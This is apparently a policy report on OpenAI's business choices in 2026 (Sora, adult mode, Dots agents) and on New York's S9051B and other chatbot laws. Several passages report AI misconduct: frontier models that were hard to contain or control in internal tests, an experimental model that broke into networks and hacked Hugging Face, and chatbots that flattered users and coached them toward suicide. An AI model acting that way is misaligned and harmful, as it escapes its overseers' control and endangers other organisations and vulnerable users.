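A shortage of chips can give OpenAI a reason to close even a popular, profitable entertainment product. Suppose, using invented figures, that an hour on a chip costs OpenAI $3 and brings in $4 if the chip makes videos or $8 if it runs a coding tool for businesses. If OpenAI can get as many chips as it wants, it should sell both, because each earns more than it costs. If it can't get more chips, an hour spent on video makes a $1 profit but gives up the $5 profit from the coding tool, leaving OpenAI $4 worse off.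 Economists call what the best alternative would have earned the opportunity cost. Sora wasn't profitable, so OpenAI had even more reason to close it.

Several reports support this account. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that before announcing the closure, OpenAI moved Sora's computing power to a new model, code-named Spud, that runs its coding and business products. In *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning*, Tangermann concludes from the *Journal*'s reporting that the need for computing power mattered more than the bills or the copyright disputes. Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator* quotes Altman as saying that he loved Sora but that OpenAI needed to concentrate its computing power on the "next generation of automated researchers and companies". An AI that does OpenAI's own research has no outside buyer, so OpenAI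 gave up Sora partly to pursue its own ambitions.

Sora users also made unauthorised videos of public figures, and celebrities' estates complained. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* argues that closing the app removed a category of legal risk before a possible stock market listing. Sacra's *Why Sora failed* (2026) notes that two competitors, Google and ByteDance, could train video models on YouTube and TikTok, and that people mostly watched AI videos on the big social networks anyway. Legal risk and competition both lowered what OpenAI could hope to earn from an hour of video, which made Sora look even worse compared with coding.

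Luminate suggests that OpenAI might have closed Sora even if the app had been growing fast. If so, the closure is poor evidence of how much people want AI entertainment. ChatGPT's users were making more pictures while OpenAI was shutting Sora down. Entertainment products could also return once chips are plentiful, because a product would then only need to earn more than it costs to run.

The new focus had exceptions. OpenAI kept testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and in early April Simo announced that the company had bought the talk show TBPN, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026).

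### The adult mode

In October 2025 Altman promised that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for verified adults (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*). He compared the change to film ratings and said that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world", a remark quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Abandons ChatGPT's Adult Mode, Days After Shutting Down Sora*. OpenAI planned the launch for December, then for early 2026. In March it delayed the mode again to work on features that more users needed, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*. Those features included personality and personalisation, which could themselves make ChatGPT more of a companion.

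On 25 March the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shelved the adult mode indefinitely. Engineers had struggled to train models to write explicit material after building them to avoid it. When they added sexual content to the training data, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

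OpenAI also couldn't reliably keep children out. Its software estimates users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, and it misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports 100 million underage users a week, so about 12 million of them could have been eligible for erotic chats. OpenAI said its error rate was normal for the industry. A stricter setting would block more minors but would also require more adults to prove their age.

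Age checks probably weren't the deciding factor, though. OpenAI could have required an identity document from everyone who switched the mode on. That would have put off some customers and raised privacy concerns, but it would have kept out most children. It wouldn't have stopped adults from becoming attached to the chatbot, which was what worried OpenAI's wellbeing advisers. They unanimously opposed the mode, and one warned that it could become a "sexy suicide coach". A senior employee left over the plan and told the *Financial Times* that AI shouldn't replace friends or family, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*.

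Some investors objected, asking why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". By contrast, a specialist quoted in *Dating chatbot expert* (O'Brien, 2025) thought erotic content would bring OpenAI "quick money". The investors were probably right that the upside was small. Appfigures' estimate for all companion apps in 2025 comes to less than 1% of OpenAI's revenue that year. Even if that estimate misses much of the market for explicit content, that market would have had to grow many times over to matter much to OpenAI.

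The order of events suggests that money counted for more than the advisers' warning. The advisers objected while OpenAI was developing the mode, but the company stopped only after investors and staff objected too. Investors had meanwhile seen from the scandal over Grok's sexualised images what such a product could cost. OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. That condition is sensible, since most trials of companion chatbots have lasted a month or less, but it also lets the company postpone the decision indefinitely.

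OpenAI has not cancelled the adult mode outright. In September 2026, the project still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). By early December, OpenAI had not released the mode.

OpenAI found another use for its age estimates. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company began moving every user it identifies as under 18 to a version of ChatGPT that avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings. If the software mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult, it does less damage than it could have with an adult mode, because the child gets the ordinary ChatGPT, which still restricts erotica. Adults keep a chatbot that can express feelings, so OpenAI has given up one companion-like feature but not warmth in general.

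### Consumer money and business money

OpenAI turned toward business customers while most of its money still came from consumers. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that ordinary ChatGPT users provided about 70% of its annualised revenue of $13 billion. Reuters reported the same month that business customers provided about 80% of Anthropic's annualised revenue, which was approaching $7 billion. Both companies have changed a great deal since these reports, which came out shortly before OpenAI's change of focus.

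| October 2025, annualised | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $13 billion | nearly $7 billion |
| From consumers | about $9 billion | about $1.4 billion |
| From businesses and other sources | about $4 billion | about $5.6 billion |

Anthropic had about half of OpenAI's revenue but probably earned more from businesses, though the split is approximate because the two companies may define business customers differently. That helps explain why OpenAI's leaders worried about a rival whose chatbot has far fewer users. According to The Decoder, pressure from Anthropic finally led OpenAI to give up Sora.

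OpenAI seems to have given more weight to how much it expected to earn from each additional chip than to its current revenue, which would have favored consumers. A consumer on a $20 subscription pays the same whether or not OpenAI adds a video app, so the app brings in more money only if it attracts or keeps subscribers. A business that pays by use spends more as its use grows. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was also setting up a venture, reportedly valued at $10 billion, to distribute its technology. Axios explains that AI companies often make such deals with private-equity firms, which own many businesses that could become large customers.

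Investors also influenced the decision, because OpenAI was spending more than it earned and needed their money. Those who saw little upside in erotica preferred a "super app" that would combine ChatGPT with coding tools, The Next Web reports. Their reluctance helped keep OpenAI from starting a companion business, just as investors' reluctance helped end Character.AI's.

OpenAI's advertising income depends on people using the free and cheap versions of ChatGPT often. The company therefore still has a reason to make ChatGPT pleasant to return to, but less reason to run expensive entertainment products that few people use.

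### Where the high-stakes work happens

Some high-stakes use happens in the public chatbot, where people ask about medicines, debts and suicidal thoughts. But many tasks where one error could harm large numbers of people happen elsewhere. For example, a hospital's software team might ask a coding agent to rewrite the program that checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations. A mistake could affect thousands of patients, even if none of them had ever used ChatGPT.

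That request would not appear in OpenAI's Signals, which leaves out business accounts and the coding agent Codex. Agents are also moving into other kinds of office work. Heath (2026) interviewed the Codex team in the week OpenAI announced it was ending Sora, and reported that OpenAI was shifting resources because coding agents had become useful for much more than coding.

Counting requests would give a misleading picture of use even if the records were complete. Suppose 99 of every 100 requests are chat messages, and the other is for an agent to spend an afternoon working on a program, which takes 10,000 times as much computing as one message. Chat would then make up 99% of requests but only about 1% of computing (99 parts in 10,099). These figures are invented, but the same distortion occurs whenever some requests need much more computing than others. A developer that is short of chips has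 to pay attention to chat's share of computing, while outsiders usually see only its share of requests.

The strongest models may not be on sale. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. In November 2026 Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that OpenAI and Anthropic both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

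If the companies kept their best models internal, the public would know AI mainly from weaker ones. Those could still be very good at conversation and pictures, so the public product might come to look more like a toy or a friend while the company's most consequential AI did research the public didn't see. Safety concerns, not consumer demand, would then have caused the drift in what outsiders can see.

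Sora's launch proved a poor guide to OpenAI's direction. Newport treated the decision to release the app as a telling sign about the company's future. The suspicion was reasonable, since a company confident of transforming the economy might not be expected to bother with a feed of funny videos. Six months later, however, OpenAI was closing the feed to free chips for automated research. The closure is hardly a better guide to the whole industry, because Meta had its own video feed and far more advertising to sell beside it.

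Some of the AI use that the public can't see is low-stakes. Employees also use business accounts to write birthday messages, and coding agents build games. OpenAI could publish a breakdown by task of what its agents and business accounts do, as it does for personal accounts, without naming any customer. That would show how much of this work is high-stakes, though it wouldn't cover unreleased models.

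### Dots

OpenAI's newest consumer product is a set of personal agents called Dots. The company launched them in September 2026 for its more expensive plans and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). A Dot can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts its user connects, and it can start a task without being asked.

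Dots bring some of the technology behind business agents to ordinary customers, along with some of the risk. An agent that misunderstands a request for a cheap flight may buy the wrong ticket, whereas a chatbot would only give a bad answer. Axios warned in March that agents would raise untested questions of legal liability. That week, OpenAI was retreating from online shopping, having decided that ChatGPT would help people browse products but no longer focus on handling the purchase. By December it was selling agents that could make purchases.

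## New York's chatbot law and the rules around it

OpenAI could decide for itself whether to close Sora or release an adult mode, but developers that serve children in New York will soon have less choice. On 28 October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and bars chatbots from simulating emotion with users under 18, flattering them or claiming a relationship with them. A dozen states had already passed laws on companion chatbots by September. It is hard to tell whether these laws have drawn lawmakers' attention away from severe risks, such as AI systems that carry out cyberattacks.

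### Which chatbots and users S9051B covers

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) refers to "AI companion features" in its title but covers far more than companion apps. It applies to any generative AI system that people use through ordinary written or spoken language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok almost certainly qualify, and so do most tutoring programs.

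The law exempts systems that a business uses internally. It also exempts customer-service bots and tools for efficiency, research or technical help, but only if they can't respond on other topics. A general-purpose assistant can't meet that condition because it answers questions on many topics.

A "covered minor" is someone the company actually knows to be under 18. Companies can't avoid the restrictions by not asking users' ages, because a company may offer the barred features only if it has used an approved method to check the user's age and doesn't know that the user is a minor. A company that checks nobody's age must therefore switch the features off for everyone in New York, including adults.

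### The twelve barred features

The examples in the table are invented.

| Clause | What a chatbot must not do with a user under 18 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a | Suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions, even as a fictional character | "I'm Juliet, and I'm in love" |
| b | Claim or imply a personal or professional relationship, or authority over the user | "As your tutor, I expect better" |
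| c | Present opinions as its own, or make emotional appeals | "I prefer your second opening" |
| d | Flatter the user or be sycophantic | "What a brilliant question!" |
| e | Raise the user's emotions unasked | "Are you lonely tonight?" |
| f | Use health, wellbeing or personal information from over 12 hours ago or an earlier session | "Has your headache gone?" |
| g | Deceive minors about being a machine without feelings | "I get sad when you log off" |
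| h | Simulate companionship, or deceive minors, in other ways that the attorney general bars by regulation | Possibly an affection score like Ani's |
| i | Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | Praise for skipping meals |
| j | Encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help | "Don't tell your mother about this" |
| k | Put engagement ahead of its safety limits | Prolonging a chat about self-harm |
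| l | Produce or facilitate sexually explicit material | Explicit role-play |

Hardly anyone defends the conduct in the last four clauses. The earlier clauses are more contentious because they bar things that good teachers and ordinary books do. Clause (a) also applies to entertainment. A chatbot probably couldn't play a sea captain for a 16-year-old, even though the same teenager could read a novel narrated by one.

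Sycophancy is particularly hard to ban because developers don't know how to eliminate it. Anthropic tried to prevent it but still found it in some of Claude's advice. If every flattering reply breaks the law, no current chatbot could comply. But the law bars "design features" that produce such replies, and a court might decide that this covers only flattery that a company built in or knowingly left in place.

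### A homework assistant that says it is sorry

Suppose a 15-year-old in Buffalo tells a homework assistant on Monday that she is dreading a chemistry test. On Tuesday she asks it to explain moles. Before answering, it checks on her, as a kind teacher might well do: "I'm sorry you were so worried yesterday. How are you feeling now?"

The assistant falls under the law because it adapts its replies during a conversation. Its maker could try to claim the exemption for research or technical help, but would have to show that the assistant can't respond to anything else, even though it has just responded to a user's worry.

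The assistant's clearest breach is using Monday's message. The worry concerns her wellbeing and is about 24 hours old, so clause (f) bars the assistant from using it. The assistant would also have broken the rule if she had closed the program and reopened it ten minutes later, because that would be a new session. Asking how she feels probably breaks clause (e), since she had asked only about chemistry.

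The apology is the hardest part to judge. "Sorry, I can't open that file" is a convention that suggests no emotion. "I'm sorry you were so worried" sounds more like sympathy, and clause (a) bars a chatbot from suggesting that it has human emotions. If the girl had mentioned the test again on Tuesday, the assistant could have responded to her worry directly, but offering a revision plan would still have been safer than offering sympathy.

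The memory rule also has effects that lawmakers may not have wanted. A chatbot tutor that remembers a pupil's dyslexia and adapts its explanations is using health information from an earlier session, and so is a chatbot that leaves peanuts out of a recipe because the user mentioned an allergy last week. Clause (f) has no exception for safety, though a company would want its chatbot to connect a boy's message about harming himself on Monday with his question about painkillers on Tuesday.

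The evidence is also weaker for restricting memory than for restricting warmth or flattery, because memory made little difference in the British trial. However, all the trial's participants were adults.

### Age checks and penalties

Until the attorney general issues more detailed rules, companies may use any reasonable method of checking age that is hard to evade and keeps little data. They can accept a user's word only if the user claims to be a minor. They must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the company. They must delete the information immediately after the check unless another law requires them to keep it.

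Only the attorney general can enforce S9051B. Courts can order a company to stop, repay profits, destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, and pay up to $25,000 per violation. The law doesn't define how to count violations. If a faulty feature sends one flattering reply to each of 10,000 teenagers, the maximum penalty could be $25,000 if the feature counts as one violation, or $250 million if each reply does. The maximum penalty for 212 violations would have used up all of Character.AI's revenue for August 2026.

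### Why New York acted

State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced the bill in January 2026 after working on it with Attorney General Letitia James and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that the Assembly passed it unanimously and that its sponsor there, Alex Bores, argued that legislators had to prevent deaths like Adam Raine's. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* reports that when Hochul signed it, she shared a letter from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot.

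Deaths therefore did more than usage figures to bring about the law. Still, many young people use chatbots for comfort. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. A RAND study from June 2026 found that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked chatbots for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The figures don't conflict, because RAND asked about a much narrower kind of use and included young adults.

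### How other states regulate companions

New York already had a law on AI companions, which took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, direct users to crisis services, and regularly remind them that they are talking to an AI, according to Flack Broadcasting. S9051B leaves these duties in place.

California's SB 243, which became law on 13 October 2025, takes a similar approach. A company must have a protocol for keeping content about suicide out of its chatbot's replies and for referring users to help. It must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI when a reasonable person might be misled. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. Unlike S9051B, SB 243 lets injured people sue the company themselves, for at least $1,000 per violation.

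*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compared the laws that twelve states had passed by 1 September. Three were already in effect, and nine were due to take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. Ten also include protections for minors. New York's law was one of the two that did not, and S9051B adds them.

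| Law | Takes effect | Main approach |
|---|---|---|
| New York's first companion law | November 2025 | Crisis protocols and AI notices for all users |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Crisis protocols and AI notices, with extra duties for minors |
| Connecticut | 2027 | No companion for minors if the company could foresee certain harmful interactions |
| New York, S9051B | January 2027 | Twelve features barred for minors, with age checks |
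| California, SB 1119 | July 2027 for its main duties | Risk assessments before release, and independent audits |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, California's second companion law, on 10 September 2026. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla calls it Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. Before a company releases a new or substantially changed companion, it must document the risks to children and summarise its tests for each harm the law lists. Independent auditors then check whether the company has complied, according to CalMatters. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law also limits how long minors can talk to a chatbot and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

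California mainly regulates how a company decides that a chatbot is safe, while New York bans particular kinds of reply. Under California's approach, the homework assistant's maker would have to assess before release whether remembering pupils' worries could harm them, record its tests, and show the results to an auditor. If the tests found that the memory helped, the company might be able to keep it. New York's rule is easier for an outsider to check, because anyone can see a chatbot bring up yesterday's worry. California's approach depends on how honestly the company tests and how demanding the auditors are.

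OpenAI supported SB 1119, praising it for combining strong protections with "continued access to useful AI tools". A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the duties too prescriptive, and a startup group argued that they would cost small companies disproportionately, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1119*. OpenAI can absorb the cost of an audit more easily than a new competitor can, and it already had a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, so its support is not strong evidence that the law demands little.

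### Eight states against OpenAI

Attorneys general can also act under older laws. In October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that the company broke state consumer protection laws by harming children and misleading adults about how safe ChatGPT was. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states say ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves.

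Of the eight states, only Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are among the twelve with companion laws, and none of those three laws takes effect before 2027. The other five didn't need a chatbot law to sue. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, explained that separate suits let each state rely on its own consumer fraud law (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*).

OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. The allegations may all predate the version for teenagers that it introduced in August. The states doubt that the newer version is safer, and Common Sense Media reported in October that some of its protections didn't work as intended. The courts have not yet ruled on these claims.

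### China and the European Union

The American laws give minors the most protection and leave adults largely to their own judgement. Draft rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 went further. They would protect users of all ages on services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. Companies would have to watch for signs of dependence and intervene, remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a human take over when someone threatened suicide. The draft would also bar companies from designing a service to replace people's social lives.

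The Chinese draft fits what researchers have measured better than S9051B does, since the participants who grew attached to friendly chatbots in the British trial were adults. But it would reduce users' privacy, because a company can't detect growing dependence without monitoring users' emotions over time. New York bars companies from using much of that information about minors. Chinese regulators have sometimes softened a draft before putting it into force, as they did with their 2023 rules on generative AI, so the draft is better evidence of their concerns than of what companies must do.

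The European Union has no law specifically for AI companions. Its AI Act bans systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or by exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty, and it requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI. The ban would be hard to apply to a friendly chatbot that slowly makes someone dependent, because a regulator would have to prove both the manipulation and the harm. Data-protection law has been more useful so far, and Italy used it to fine Replika's developer.

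### Objections and replies

**Age checks** affect everyone. An adult New Yorker who wants a chatbot that remembers last week's diagnosis will have to show that they are an adult, possibly to a company they don't trust. Users can avoid giving government identification and companies must delete the data, which reduces the burden but doesn't remove it. The checks are also sometimes wrong, as OpenAI found when it planned its adult mode.

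In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, Ambrose (2026) proposes that parents mark a device as a child's, so that apps can restrict their content without checking anyone else's age. This would spare adults from age checks and collect less data. But it would not protect a teenager whose parents never change the setting, and the children who most need protection may have the least attentive parents.

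Free speech is a bigger legal problem for some clauses than for others. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, because children have a right to fiction too. But in 2025 it upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check users' ages. New York's ban on sexual material therefore looks fairly secure, while its bans on opinions and fictional characters look vulnerable.

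New York could reply that a chatbot's output isn't speech in the constitutional sense, or that the law regulates how a product behaves. In May 2025, at an early stage of the Character.AI case, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties then settled, so no appeals court ruled on the point.

Some people who accept the law's aims worry that its terms are vague. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection and AI governance, said it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The attorney general can clarify the terms by regulation, but companies had only nine weeks between the signing and the start date, and a cautious one may block minors altogether.

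The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* made that objection to an earlier version, which it said would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools. Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed AB 1064 in 2025, a California bill that would have barred children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. Supporters can reply that S9051B bans certain features rather than chatbots themselves. A plain assistant that answers questions, remembers nothing personal and doesn't flatter would be legal, and many parents would probably prefer it.

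Ambrose is also concerned about the **patchwork of state laws**. Colorado and Georgia require companies to estimate users' ages, though Georgia only where the risk of sexual content justifies it. Oregon expects companies to use clinical expertise in deciding how a chatbot responds to someone who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts. Washington bars chatbots from claiming to be human to any user, while several other states bar this only with minors. A large company could follow the strictest version of each rule nationwide, but a startup may not be able to afford lawyers to work out which version is strictest.

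A single federal law would solve this, but the states see little prospect of one. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, told reporters in October that members of Congress had submitted more than 150 bills, the vast majority of which hadn't had a committee vote, and he called it "foolish" to wait.

Ambrose accepts that children's suicides and other recent tragedies show a need for regulation, but warns against moral panic and scapegoating sycophancy. The deaths justify crisis protocols better than the whole list of twelve features. But the evidence on sycophancy supports New York's position more than Ambrose's, since the three-week study of sycophantic chatbots found that they left adults less satisfied with their real social lives.

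### Do chatbot laws crowd out rules on severe risks?

New York and California were the most active states on chatbots, and they also led on severe AI risks rather than neglecting them. Newsom signed California's law on frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, in September 2025, two weeks before he signed SB 243. That December, Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which requires developers of such models to write safety plans and report threatening incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect in January 2027, the same month as S9051B, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025).

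Several politicians worked on both chatbot bills and bills on the risks of advanced AI. Bores sponsored the RAISE Act and the chatbot bill in the Assembly. Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the Senate, helped introduce S9051B. In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 to make developers test advanced AI for catastrophic risks, and another a month later to ban AI companions for minors.

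Counts of bills and laws support the opposite view. Ambrose counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety by August 2026. Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, and Tobey and colleagues list eight laws on mental health chatbots. Rhode Island is in both groups, so 19 states had at least one such law. Only California and New York had laws on frontier AI by early 2026, although the Illinois legislature later passed a similar bill.

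The gap exaggerates the difference in attention. A chatbot law mainly protects people in the state that passed it, so each state has its own reason to pass one, and even a thirteenth companion law gives new protection to millions of people. A developer usually writes one safety plan for a model, whichever state requires it. According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), New York and California were in practice setting the rules for frontier developers throughout the country. A third frontier law that copies the first two may change very little.

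The emphasis of New York's AI legislation still changed in 2026. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* describes that year's session as a shift from regulating AI developers to regulating how people use AI. Besides the chatbot bill, legislators passed measures on toys, personalised prices, training data and jobs, most of which had nothing to do with companionship. But the state had enacted its frontier law the year before, so it could take up these subjects without neglecting severe risks.

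Federal politics may push states toward chatbot laws more strongly than consumer demand does. A week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that aimed to override state AI laws. It called for a national law that would replace them but leave state child-safety laws in place. A legislator who wants a bill to survive therefore has a reason to write about children rather than catastrophic risks, even if voters care equally about both.

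Congress has passed no general law on either subject. The main relevant law it has passed is the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which covers non-consensual intimate images, including AI-made ones. In April 2026 Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced the CHATBOT Act, which would let parents set time limits and turn off rewards and notifications. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. Federal attention to companions has clearly increased, but frontier bills would probably have stalled in Congress anyway, as most AI bills do.

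In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a related worry, that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. In survey experiments with 10,800 people, headlines about catastrophic AI risks made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. The study covered the public rather than legislators, and it looked for distraction in the opposite direction. Even so, the result counts against the idea that people have a fixed amount of concern about AI to divide up. Because legislators' time is limited, a record of the bills that committees dropped would be more informative than a survey.

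### Powers that could later serve for severe risks

Chatbot laws might even help with severe risks, by creating audits and legal precedents that other rules can use. SB 1119 will create demand for people who can inspect a developer's tests and judge whether it followed its own procedures. Newsom signed it in the same week as two bills that set standards for independent AI auditors, according to CalMatters. A firm that has learned to audit a chatbot's safety tests will know something about auditing tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons, though it would need different specialists.

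Liability rulings about chatbots could apply more directly to other AI systems. Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI included product liability claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). As in the families' suits in San Francisco, much depends on whether ChatGPT counts as a product or a service. If courts call it a product, a hospital harmed by an AI agent's cyberattack could rely on the same ruling. If OpenAI wins on that question, the hospital would probably have to prove negligence, which is harder.

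The eight states' lawsuits against OpenAI already cover both harm to teenagers and rogue agents. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke into several computer networks and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Iowa then led 15 states in demanding an explanation, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Two months later Iowa was among the states that sued. The suits accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety testing, and Idaho's complaint alleges "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

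These tools have limits when the risk is severe. S9051B and SB 1119 apply to chatbots that a company offers to users, so they wouldn't cover a dangerous model that a developer keeps for its own research. The model that hacked Hugging Face was experimental, and an audit of ChatGPT's behaviour with children would probably not have covered it. Consumer protection suits usually come after the harm, so they are poorly suited to a disaster that can't be undone. The states could also win on harm to children alone, in which case OpenAI might pay heavily without any court deciding whether it had tested its agents properly.
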